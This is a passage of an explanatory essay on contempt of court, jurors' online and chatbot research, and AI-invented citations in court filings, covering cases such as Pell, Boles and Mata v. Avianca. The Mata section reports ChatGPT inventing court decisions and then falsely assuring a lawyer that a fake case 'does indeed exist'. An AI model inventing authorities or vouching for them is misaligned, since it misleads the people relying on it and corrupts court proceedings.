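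The government included the scheme in its Criminal Justice and Courts Bill. Its fact sheet, *Criminal Justice & Courts Bill*, described the scheme as a new defence that would spare media organisations from monitoring all their content. Publishers were wary from the start, and Guardian News & Media expected a "mixed impact", according to the trade-press report *Changes proposed to contempt law for online publishing*.

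By June 2014 opponents were describing the defence as a power of censorship. In *Index calls on Westminster to redraft justice bill* (2014), Index on Censorship objected that the Attorney General, a member of the government, could require publishers to remove articles from their archives or face prosecution. InPublishing's *Attorney General Withdraws Take Down Clauses* reported that Dominic Grieve, then Attorney General, met media groups. The Society of Editors told him that there was no pressing problem and that existing powers were enough. Parliament's human rights committee thought the clauses "in principle an improvement" but was concerned about the safeguards around the notices.

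On 30 June the government dropped the proposal. In a written statement, *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill*, Grieve (2014) still called it balanced, but it was meant to help the media, and the media did not want it.

Publishers thereby kept a rule that was, on paper, harsher on them. If *Beggs* and the Harwood ruling are right, an old article can put its publisher in contempt without warning. Their choice makes sense if they expected few prosecutions under the old rule and regular notices under the new one. The Commission, however, had expected removal orders to be very rare. Parliament passed the other half of the Commission's plan, the 2015 offences for jurors, but left the law on archives as it was. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) nonetheless lists the 2013 report as "Implemented".

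### Australia: Mokbel and Pell

Australian judges ordered publishers to remove online articles before notorious trials, and appeal courts overturned the orders. Tony Mokbel, a Melbourne drug trafficker, fled during his trial in 2006, and police caught him in Greece the following year. Before his later trials, a judge ordered news companies to remove articles about him from their websites. In *News Digital Media v Mokbel* (2010), the Victorian Court of Appeal set the orders aside as unnecessary. A juror could find the articles only by searching for them, against the judge's instructions, and other copies would have stayed online.

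Mondaq describes orders that New South Wales judges made before the trials of Fadi and Michael Ibrahim and Rodney Atkinson. The orders banned anyone from giving the public access, including over the internet, to material about any criminal case in which the three had been defendants or witnesses. State law allowed such an order only if it was "necessary" to prevent prejudice to justice. In 2012 the Court of Criminal Appeal overturned the orders, reasoning that an ineffective order could not be necessary.

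The U.S. Supreme Court had made a similar point in the 1976 Nebraska case. But a court that follows this reasoning and refuses to remove the first ten copies because an eleventh exists will never remove anything, even when most jurors who searched would have stopped at the first page of results.

Australian courts still ban reports of a current trial when another trial of the same person is due to follow. Cardinal George Pell, one of the Vatican's most senior officials, was facing two trials in Melbourne in 2018 over separate allegations of child sexual abuse. Chief Judge Peter Kidd banned reports of the first trial throughout Australia, including on any website accessible there. On 11 December the jury convicted Pell of abusing two choirboys in the 1990s. American news sites reported the verdict within about a day.

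Australian editors could see the story on foreign websites but could not print it. Melbourne's *Herald Sun* ran the word "CENSORED" across its front page. Several outlets reported that a prominent Australian, whom they could not name, had been convicted of a serious crime and that foreign media were covering it, which more or less told readers what to search for. Prosecutors dropped the second case in February 2019, and Kidd lifted the ban.

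In 2021 twelve Australian media companies pleaded guilty to contempt, and prosecutors dropped the charges against individual journalists. Justice John Dixon fined the companies about A$1.1 million in total. The foreign outlets that had named Pell paid no fines. The High Court of Australia had already overturned Pell's convictions in April 2020.

It is hard to say whether the ban worked, because the second jury never sat. It kept Pell's name out of Australian newspapers and broadcasts for eleven weeks, which may be useful, since many people follow the news without looking for it abroad. But it did little to stop curious people from looking up the case on their phones, and curious jurors are the most likely to break a judge's instruction.

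### New Zealand: Grace Millane

Google broke a New Zealand court order in December 2018. Police had charged a man with murdering Grace Millane, a British traveller, in Auckland. The judge refused to keep the man's name secret, but his lawyers said they would appeal, so the name had to stay secret in the meantime. British newspapers printed it anyway. Google then sent New Zealand subscribers an automatic email about popular searches, with the man's name in the subject line.

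Readers had to visit a foreign website to see the British reports, but Google emailed the name to people who had asked only for a list of trending topics, and nobody at the company had to decide to publish it. Google suspended these emails in New Zealand in July 2019 after complaints from the justice minister, Andrew Little. A jury convicted the man that November. Because he faced other charges, the courts kept his name secret until December 2020, two years after it became available in much of the world.

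New Zealand's Contempt of Court Act 2019 replaced much of the older judge-made law with written rules. It covers publications that create a real risk of prejudicing a jury trial, orders to take down online material, and jurors who research their own cases. It grew out of a 2017 Law Commission report and was not a response to the Millane case. The Act doesn't solve the problem of foreign publishers, because a New Zealand court still has little power over a newspaper in London.

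### Southport and the gap that false claims filled

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police arrested him at once, which made the case active. People online falsely claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat, and gave him an invented name. Riots began in Southport the next evening and spread across the country. According to the Law Commission's *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025), the violence injured many hundreds of people, including 300 police officers, and led to hundreds of prosecutions.

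Critics blamed contempt law, arguing that it made officials afraid to say anything about the suspect's ethnicity or immigration status, and that their silence left an "information vacuum" for false claims to fill. In their view, the harm came from what the authorities did not publish, whereas the usual concern is harm from publicity.

The law was probably only part of the cause. By the day after the attack, police had said that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and this did not stop the false story. The Commission also thinks that publishing a suspect's name, age, nationality or ethnicity will not usually create a substantial risk to a trial. If so, the police could have said more than they did, and held back because they were unsure of the law. The attacker pleaded guilty in January 2025, so no jury had to decide his guilt.

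### The 2025 recommendations

The Commission was already reviewing contempt law. In its consultation paper of July 2024, it had asked whether a case should become active at arrest or at charge, without proposing either, as Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission publishes consultation paper on reforming law of contempt of court* reported. After the riots, ministers asked it to speed up part of the work. In November 2025 it published the first part of its report, which would change the rules for publishers as follows:

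| | Current law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal case becomes active | At arrest, warrant, summons or charge | At charge |
| It stops being active | At acquittal or sentence | At verdict or guilty plea |
| Knowledge that a case is active | Publishers must prove they had no reason to suspect it | The party bringing the case must prove publishers knew of a risk |
| Test of harm | Substantial risk of serious prejudice | The same |

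The Law Commission argued that the law should not make publishers prove their innocence when the penalty may be prison. It also wanted to give the authorities more freedom to counter misinformation, according to an article in the *New Law Journal*. Someone who publishes before a charge in order to interfere with justice would still be in contempt, but prosecutors would have to prove that intention.

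Whether the change is safe for defendants depends on how far jurors forget what they read, listen to the evidence and obey the judge, and on how far the 2015 offences deter them from looking up the material again. The evidence for most of these effects is too weak to show that the change is safe, although studies of real verdicts give the Commission some support.

The law firm Peters & Peters (2026) warned that suspects could face negative reporting between arrest and charge, although privacy law would still protect their identities. Reporters are most eager to find neighbours, former partners and old convictions during that period. Even the current English rule would not have covered most of the Cleveland newspaper campaign against Sam Sheppard, which came before his arrest.

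If courts keep following the Harwood ruling, an article posted lawfully after an arrest could become a contempt of court once prosecutors bring a charge, unless the publisher takes it down. Parliament would need to settle that point for publishers to benefit much from the extra freedom the proposal would give them.

The Law Commission refused to list facts that are always safe to publish, because any of them might matter in a particular case. A suspect's immigration status could be central if they are charged with an immigration offence. The Commission's summary is cautious about both immigration status and religion, but its announcement, *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws*, lists both among the details that will generally be safe. Editors and police press officers, who may have to decide late at night, would want clearer guidance.

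The Commission also rejected a wider defence for publishing in the public interest or for public safety. The best argument for such a defence is that a false rumour can get people hurt within hours, while the harm to a trial is uncertain and months away. The strongest objection is that a defendant cannot undo publicity, and may go to prison because of it, while a newspaper can usually publish the same facts after the verdict. That objection is stronger for a suspect's criminal record or alleged confession, which can wait, than for basic facts about identity that might calm a crowd. The existing test already allows this distinction if officials are willing to rely on it.

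Some publishers already go further than the law has usually allowed. Police arrested a man on 11 July 2026 over the killing of the politician Ann Widdecombe. Brooker (2026), in *Why reporting of Ann Widdecombe killing pushed legal boundaries*, reported that the *Daily Mail* named him on 17 July, three days before he was charged, and that the *Mirror*, *The Times* and *The Telegraph* followed. The BBC, *The Guardian* and Sky News waited. Media lawyers thought the Attorney General was unlikely to act. The main legal risk in naming a suspect before charge is a privacy claim, like the one that won the singer Cliff Richard damages from the BBC in 2018, but Brooker wrote that the coverage also went beyond the usual limits under contempt law.

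The government has not yet said whether it accepts the Law Commission's recommendations, which the Commission listed as "Pending" in June 2026. The Commission now expects to publish the second part of its report, along with a draft Bill, in spring 2027, so for now a case still becomes active at arrest.

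## Jurors who ask an AI chatbot

A judge who wants to keep an old newspaper article from jurors can at least find it, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and usually only the person who asked sees it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026 half of Americans said they had used an AI chatbot, up from a third in 2024, according to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), an article of advice for defence lawyers.

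### The murder trial of Lacy Boles

In December 2019 Lacy Boles told the authorities in Paulding County, Georgia, that her husband, Daniel Akers, had killed himself. Investigators noticed inconsistencies in her account, and prosecutors charged her with shooting him. The pandemic delayed the case, and jury selection began on 15 June 2026 before Judge Dean Bucci.

The next day Bucci called one of the prospective jurors back into the courtroom. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), the court clerk had told him that this person had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared its output with others waiting to be questioned. Bucci held the juror in contempt, released the rest of the group and moved the trial to November.

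Court TV did not report what the juror asked, what ChatGPT answered or how Bucci punished the juror. Even if the answer was a fair summary of old news stories, keeping the panel would have required Bucci to find out who had heard what and then trust those people to ignore it. He also decided before any witness had testified, when starting again was easiest. In Los Angeles that same month, Judge Cotton began choosing a new jury for the Chris Brown trial within hours because another group was already at the courthouse, whereas Boles waited five months.

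The contempt finding may have been reversed, or may yet be. Law360 has reported that the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed a contempt finding against a prospective juror who had discussed a criminal case with other potential jurors, but it is unclear whether that was the juror in Boles's case.

The trial went ahead in November as planned. It lasted seven days, and the jury deliberated for several hours, according to WSB-TV's *Woman who reported husband's suicide convicted of his murder* (2026). On 24 November the jurors convicted Boles of aggravated assault and felony murder (causing a death while committing another serious crime) but acquitted her of malice murder. The judge had not yet sentenced her.

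Bucci learned of the research because the prospective juror in Georgia talked about it early. Chief Justice Gilbertson of South Dakota described a wrongful-death case in which a juror ran a Google search after receiving the summons but before jury selection. Five other jurors learned of it only during deliberations, and the plaintiffs asked for a new trial after they lost. Bucci could have faced the same problem if the person in Georgia had kept quiet for a week or two.

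The Boles case seems to be the only one reported in the news so far, in any country, in which a juror or prospective juror consulted a chatbot, though courts don't always disclose what jurors did.

### How a chatbot differs from a search

The *National Law Review* article argues that AI is "far more threatening" to a trial than ordinary internet research. Jurors probably know that a Wikipedia page is informal and unverified, but a chatbot asked what counts as negligence gives them a confident, well-organised answer that sounds like a lawyer's and includes citations.

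This is plausible, but the article cites no study of how jurors react to AI answers. Google argued nearly the opposite when it defended its AI search summaries in a German court, saying that most users understand that such answers may be wrong and need checking. The closest evidence from mock juries is a 2024 experiment by Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, in which jurors' false statements about the evidence influenced participants' decisions even after a judge had warned them. A chatbot's mistake might have the same effect if a juror repeated it to the others. Researchers could test whether a chatbot makes matters worse by giving mock jurors the same false statement of law on a web page, in a chatbot's answer or from another juror, and comparing the verdicts.

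AI tools can link to their sources, but a juror can read an answer without checking them. Google says that AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, come with links for learning more, and ChatGPT can search the web and link to what it finds. With an ordinary list of search results, the juror had to pick a page and could see whether a newspaper, a law firm or a private individual had written it.

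These summaries also mean that a juror may consult AI without deciding to. On Point's radio broadcast *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes a new Google search bar that gives AI-written answers instead of links. A juror who would never ask ChatGPT about a defendant, but sees no harm in looking up one legal word, may now get an AI explanation of it. Theodora Dallas said she had wanted only a translation of "grievous". The same search today could produce a paragraph on the law of grievous bodily harm.

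#### Invented facts and the wrong law

The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) explains why generative AI makes things up. Most such programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the likely next word. Their writing resembles a person's, but they sometimes fill a gap with a false statement or a citation to a case that does not exist. This is commonly called hallucination, though the court system's advisory committee on AI thinks "confabulation" is more accurate because it means filling gaps in memory with inventions.

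That description fits a chatbot answering from its training better than one that looks things up first, though the second kind can still make things up. In the German case, the court found that Google's summary contained statements that were not in the search results.

A chatbot's false claims matter in a trial mostly because nobody can anticipate them. Before jury selection, lawyers can search for a defendant's name and see roughly what a curious juror would find. If the results are damaging, they can ask prospective jurors about them or try to move the trial. They can't prepare this way for an accusation that a chatbot makes up in a conversation with one juror.

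Still, people were posting falsehoods online long before chatbots, and they continue to, as with the false name that spread after the Southport murders. A true answer can do as much damage as a false one. In the Dallas case, the judge had kept the rape allegation from the jury although the newspaper report of it was real. More accurate chatbots would therefore remove only part of the danger. They might increase the rest, because a juror could get a reliable summary of a defendant's criminal record without reading through old articles.

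A chatbot can also state real law that does not apply to the trial. The *National Law Review* article warns that an answer may not take account of whether the case is civil or criminal, whether the court is federal or state, or which state's law governs. *New Mexico judges working on statewide guidelines for artificial intelligence use* (Bowling, 2026) reports that Antoinette Sedillo Lopez, a state senator, said at a hearing in August that she had asked an AI a legal question and it had stated the law using a bill of hers that was then before the legislature and did not pass.

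Sedillo Lopez recognised the mistake because the bill was hers. Jurors would not have that advantage, and many have told researchers that they want help with the law. The English juror who found a wrong account of joint enterprise still had to work out how it applied, whereas a chatbot will apply a mistaken rule to whatever facts the juror describes.

#### A conversation about the evidence

A juror can discuss the trial with a chatbot, which is probably the greatest difference from using a search engine. The juror could type in what two witnesses said, ask which is more believable, object to the answer and ask again. A juror could learn from a newspaper archive that a defendant has a previous conviction, but the archive can't respond to that day's testimony.

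Judges usually treat research and discussion as separate kinds of misconduct. New Mexico's civil instruction tells jurors to discuss the case only with one another, in the jury room and with everyone present. A separate paragraph forbids them to look anything up. A conversation with a chatbot can break both rules. If the juror only asks the chatbot to weigh the evidence, the conversation can break the discussion rule without introducing any new facts. Neither side could answer the chatbot's arguments, and the other jurors might not know that those arguments had influenced a vote. The juror might still see the conversation as little different from going over notes.

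No juror is known to have used a chatbot in this way during service. The concern is based on what chatbots can do and what jurors have said they find difficult.

### Why a takedown order would not work

In New Zealand, The Listener points out that a takedown order can't deal with a chatbot's answer, because the answer has no fixed web address and nobody can identify it in advance. It may change with the wording of the question or when the company updates the model. The magazine argues that the country's Supreme Court built its approach on the assumption that harmful material comes in separate pieces that a court can find and remove.

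If a court ordered the original articles removed, a chatbot that searches the web could no longer find them, but a model trained on them before the order might still reproduce their contents.

A court could instead act against the company that runs the chatbot. In England, the 2009 ruling that Google does not publish its search results might prevent this, but the German court took a different view of AI summaries in 2026. A forum post by highplainsdem (2026), *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*, reproduces part of an Ars Technica report on the ruling. The court reasoned that a search engine's list of links points to what other people have said, whereas the AI summary made "independent, new, and substantive statements". Only Google could correct those statements, so the court held it responsible for them.

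That case was about false statements, not juries. If English judges reasoned the same way, they might treat an AI company as a publisher under the Contempt of Court Act 1981. They would then have to decide whether an answer sent to one person reaches "a section of the public".

Judges could also try ordering a company to block questions about a named defendant. The objection, as in Australia's *Mokbel* case, would be that the order left too many alternatives, since people can choose among many chatbots and run some of them on their own computers. But most jurors who broke the rule would probably use whichever chatbot was already on their phone, so an order covering the two or three most popular ones might still help.

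### Instructions that mention AI

In March 2025 a committee proposed adding AI to New Mexico's civil jury instruction. The New Mexico Supreme Court published the proposed wording, which says the instruction's ban "includes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT". The proposal also replaced "Twitter" with "'X' (formerly Twitter)". Nobody commented by the public deadline of 5 April. The published proposal does not show whether the court later adopted it.

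The change would clarify the rule more than extend it. The instruction already forbids online research, and under the committee's commentary, misconduct includes referring to material not in evidence. But jurors who don't consider looking up a word to be research might not consider asking ChatGPT to explain one to be research either, and naming ChatGPT would make clear that this is forbidden.

The drafting has weaknesses. The sentence lists "blogs and social networking sites" after ChatGPT, so a juror listening to it could take all of these as examples of AI. The judge would not mention that a chatbot may invent facts or describe another state's law, although the paragraph on private experiments does explain that their results would be unreliable. The text bans using Google to research the case but does not address AI answers on an ordinary search page. It also covers only civil trials, so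 it would not have applied to a murder case like Boles's.

Jury instructions have not been the main concern of court committees working on AI. The New Mexico judges who spoke to legislators in August 2026 were writing guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people who represent themselves. One of the judges, Jane Levy, described AI as just a tool, like a spellchecker. New York's court system asked its advisory committee to examine how judges, staff, lawyers and litigants use AI. The court system's policy for judges and staff took effect in October 2025. The first list of approved programs included ChatGPT, but the policy says that general-purpose AI is not suitable for legal research. Judges could usefully give jurors the same warning, since it comes with a reason.

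Rules that describe conduct need less updating than rules that list services. Asking ChatGPT about a defendant seems to fall under the English offence of juror research, though Parliament created it more than seven years before most people had heard of chatbots. The 2020 version of the American federal model instruction names specific services but no AI chatbots, so judges who use it have to rely on its general ban on research or add chatbots themselves.

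#### Asking about AI during jury selection

The *National Law Review* article advises defence lawyers to ask for an instruction that bans generative AI by name, and to ask prospective jurors whether they use it and whether they know that it sometimes gives false information.

Courts could not use such questions to remove everyone who uses chatbots, since that would exclude about half the population. The questions also depend on honest answers, like the rest of voir dire. Their main value may be as a warning, because a person who has just told a courtroom that chatbots make mistakes may be slower to trust one that evening. Nobody seems to have tested this on jurors.

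The questions would come too late for some jurors. The Georgia juror shared the ChatGPT answer while waiting for questioning, and the South Dakota juror searched before arriving for jury selection. Even a warning during voir dire, as in the 2020 federal instruction, would have come too late for the South Dakota juror. To reach such people, courts would have to print the warning on the summons and leave off the name of the case, so that jurors had nothing to look up.

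### Proving what a juror asked

When a losing party complains that a juror used AI, the judge has to find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror typed and what answer came back. The judge needs these facts to estimate whether the answer affected the verdict.

Courts can examine physical and printed material much more easily than a chatbot's answer. The law firm FMG Law describes a Tennessee Supreme Court case, *Collier v. Roussis*, about the treatment of a pregnant woman who had a severe allergic reaction. The main issue at trial was whether her doctors should have given her epinephrine. During deliberations a juror went home, read the warning label on an EpiPen, which injects epinephrine, and told the other jurors what it said. The jury found for the defence. Courts considering that verdict could read the same label and compare it with the evidence. If the juror had asked a chatbot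 whether epinephrine is safe in pregnancy, a judge who typed in the same question months later might get a different answer.

The judge would therefore need the original conversation. Chat services often save conversations automatically, and prosecutors have used such logs against defendants. TechSpot (2026) reports that in the trial of a man accused of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors relied on his ChatGPT history. In one message he had asked whether he could be held responsible for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette. The jury split ten to two for the defence, and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said she did not think the logs proved anything.

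A saved chatbot conversation could be better evidence of juror misconduct than a search history, which shows the pages a person opened but not which parts they read. It would contain the juror's question and the full answer. But a juror can delete the conversation, and a court has no reason to ask for it unless it already suspects the juror.

Even when lawyers suspect a juror, they may ask for the wrong records. Lindsay Clancy stood trial in Massachusetts in 2026 for killing her three children. The judge declared a mistrial on 4 September because the jury could not agree, with eleven of the twelve jurors ready to find her not criminally responsible. Her lawyer then asked the court to question the twelfth juror about alleged phone use during deliberations, as Casey (2026) reported in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*. Nobody has accused the juror of wrongdoing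 or suggested that AI was involved.

Clancy's lawyer wanted a record of the juror's calls and texts between 8 a.m. and 4.30 p.m. on each day of deliberations. Such a record would not normally show questions to a chatbot, and it would miss anything a juror did at home in the evening. A court looking for AI use would need access to the juror's account with the AI company or to the phone itself, which would intrude much more on someone the state has compelled to serve.

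Jurors may also stay silent about problems if they expect a formal inquiry to follow. Law360's *Clancy Atty Seeks Jury Note, Sidebar Discussions About Juror* reports that prosecutors opposed a request to release a note about an individual juror, arguing that its release could make future juries reluctant to report problems. A judge in New South Wales could still question a suspected juror directly about a chatbot conversation, since jurors there must answer and prosecutors cannot use the answers against them.

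According to the *National Law Review* article, no one had reported a civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI by late June 2026, but such use had probably happened unnoticed. The lack of overturned verdicts is weak evidence that jurors are obeying their instructions, because a court can overturn a verdict only if someone learns of the juror's conversation with the chatbot, proves what it contained and persuades a judge that it probably mattered. The English jurors whom courts punished for online research had all told other jurors about it, as had the prospective juror in Georgia. A juror who has already discussed the evidence with a chatbot has less need to discuss it with another juror.

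## AI errors by lawyers, witnesses and judges

A lawyer's AI errors go into documents that the other side reads and the judge can check, whereas a juror's conversation with a chatbot usually leaves no trace in the court record. Judges began writing rules about lawyers' AI errors within days of the first famous case.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a reply citing several court decisions in his favour. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) described these events in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

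Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, had only limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine", and asked it for cases that supported his argument, but it made up the cases it gave him. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it for style.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. Castel could not find them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and his colleague filed extracts that ChatGPT had written. One "decision", *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed it was not authentic.

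Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, although he had already looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". On 22 June Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

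### The first rules, and one that a court rejected

On 30 May 2023, five days after Schwartz's admission and before Castel had ruled, Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, ordered lawyers in his courtroom to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges issued similar orders in June.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered the same requirement for every case before it. Thirteen judges, professors and lawyers sent comments, and many thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already oblige lawyers to file accurate information. The court agreed, dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. That was legally sound, since Castel had needed no new rule to punish Schwartz. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules already requires a reasonable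 inquiry before anyone signs a filing. A certificate might still have helped by reminding lawyers to check when they file, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The court sounded less confident two years later, when Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse". The brief before her contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first blamed the errors on public versions of the cases and did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been candid.

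Some states are writing the duty to check citations into their own rules. Florida's rules will require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a research paper on AI and missing legal authority, reports similar proposals in California and Texas.

### More cases and larger penalties

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, so the database omits fakes that nobody noticed. It had reached 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

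Among the American entries, the legal-data company Vaquill (2026) counted 4 decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. In all, people representing themselves account for 885 American entries and lawyers for 587.

The worldwide number of cases has fallen each quarter during 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and would reach about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and thinks there are relatively few cases.

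Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent quarters. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October 2026 the database held 939 decisions from before 2026, about a third more.

Tests of the models give Charlotin's explanation only mixed support. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment that gave the same hundred or so legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but performance later worsened significantly with GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives courts more to check. The experiment did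 not cover the stronger models released during 2026, and those may account for some of this year's fall.

The heaviest penalties now far exceed the $5,000 in *Mata*. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, penalties and legal fees reached $110,204. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed case-ending sanctions on a lawyer, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Most lawyers receive lighter penalties. By Vaquill's count, the median amount was $3,000 in American cases that list a dollar figure, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

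The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled assuming in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but the number of cases rose. The increase doesn't prove that penalties fail, because far more lawyers were using AI by 2025, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

The fall in 2026 also does not show that penalties work, because penalties and models changed together. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help separate the two explanations. Self-represented people have less reason to follow news about sanctions, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges were not imposing big fines on them. Fear of punishment should therefore reduce errors mainly among lawyers, while better models should reduce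 them in both groups.

### Errors by judges

In the summer of 2025 two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them, such as invented quotations. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search program. Both orders had gone out before the usual review. Each judge corrected his order and tightened his office's procedures.

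Higher courts have been stricter with mistakes in the cases they review. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which both a prosecutor and a trial judge relied on invented or misdescribed decisions. In May 2026 the state's supreme court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the judge's order. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

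A federal judiciary task force issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The short gap is mostly coincidence, because the task force was already at work before the errors came to light. The guidance leaves each court to set its own policy. It permits judges and staff to use AI but advises them to verify its output and not to delegate decisions to it.

In October 2025, New York's court system limited judges and staff to approved AI programs and required training. California requires its courts to adopt policies on output invented by AI. These rules might have prevented the intern's and the clerk's mistakes if both had followed them, but Neals wrote that his chambers already prohibited such use of AI.

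### A witness who prepared with a chatbot

In England, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some involved evidence, including one in which a police officer put a transcript of interviews into Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

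Another of that year's cases was a rape trial in Lewes, in southern England, in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination the defence questioned where the complainant had been that night, and the next day the complainant brought in phone screenshots to show it. The defence asked to see the whole phone, and the judge ordered a full download.

Two documents summarised the complainant's account and set out 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". English law forbids coaching witnesses because a coached witness may change their account, even unconsciously, to fit what seems to be needed. The trial judge decided that a fair trial was no longer possible and stopped the case.

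The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 4 June 2026 and ordered a retrial. Lady Justice May (2026), in *R v FGD*, reasoned that the complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded long before they used AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The jury could see the documents, hear the complainant questioned about them and receive a firm direction from the judge. That remedy relies on jurors following directions, and the experiments on inadmissible evidence give some reason to doubt that they do. But the judge would be asking jurors to weigh the coaching openly, which is easier than disregarding evidence they have heard.

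May also pointed out that human coaching happens in private, whereas everything the AI "coach" had supplied was on record. But the court did not know what the complainant had typed, so it could not tell whether they had asked for practice questions or for a better story. The defence also did not accept that AI had written the documents.

May wrote that all witnesses for either side should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence. She suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee on criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate this use. She added that complainants in sexual cases have a practical reason to avoid AI, because using it may expose much more of their phones to a search.

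American rule-makers have concentrated instead on machine output offered as evidence. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require such output to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony when no expert witness explains it. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It would not cover invented citations, which are not evidence, or testimony from a witness who had rehearsed with a chatbot.

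### Whether visibility explains the speed

Judge Starr's order came three months after the false filing in *Mata*. By 2010, the English handbook for judges contained a model direction against internet searches by jurors, but Parliament did not create an offence until 2015, ten years after the appeal over jurors' printouts.

A plausible explanation is that lawyers' AI errors are easier to detect than jurors' online searches. A lawyer signs the filing, the other side has every reason to check it, and a cited case either exists or doesn't. A juror's search at home usually gives a court nothing similar to check.

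But the Cleveland newspapers' campaign against Sam Sheppard was highly visible, and the Supreme Court still took almost twelve years to respond. No one could see how the campaign affected the jurors. So whether the harm is easy to prove may matter more than whether the conduct is visible.

The power to make rules also matters. Starr could bind the lawyers in his courtroom on his own, and he was only adding a certificate to an existing duty. Making juror research a crime took an Act of Parliament. In *FGD* the appeal judges had the coaching documents but left any general rule to other bodies. The Fifth Circuit knew of the problem and had the power to act, but chose not to. *Mata* was also an unusually good news story, with fake judicial opinions and a famous new product, and press attention probably led some judges to act sooner. With so few cases, it is hard to separate these causes.

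AI errors are also becoming harder to spot. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a free lookup tool will expose a case that does not exist, but catching a real case that does not support the point takes careful reading, and spotting an argument that quietly damages the client takes a lawyer who knows the dispute. In *Fletcher*, most of the invented quotations were attributed to real decisions, so checking that the cases existed would not have exposed them.

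A lawyer who admits an error may still not fully correct it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations. The opposing lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

Software can take over some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84.4%, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. All the models did poorly on the subtler errors.

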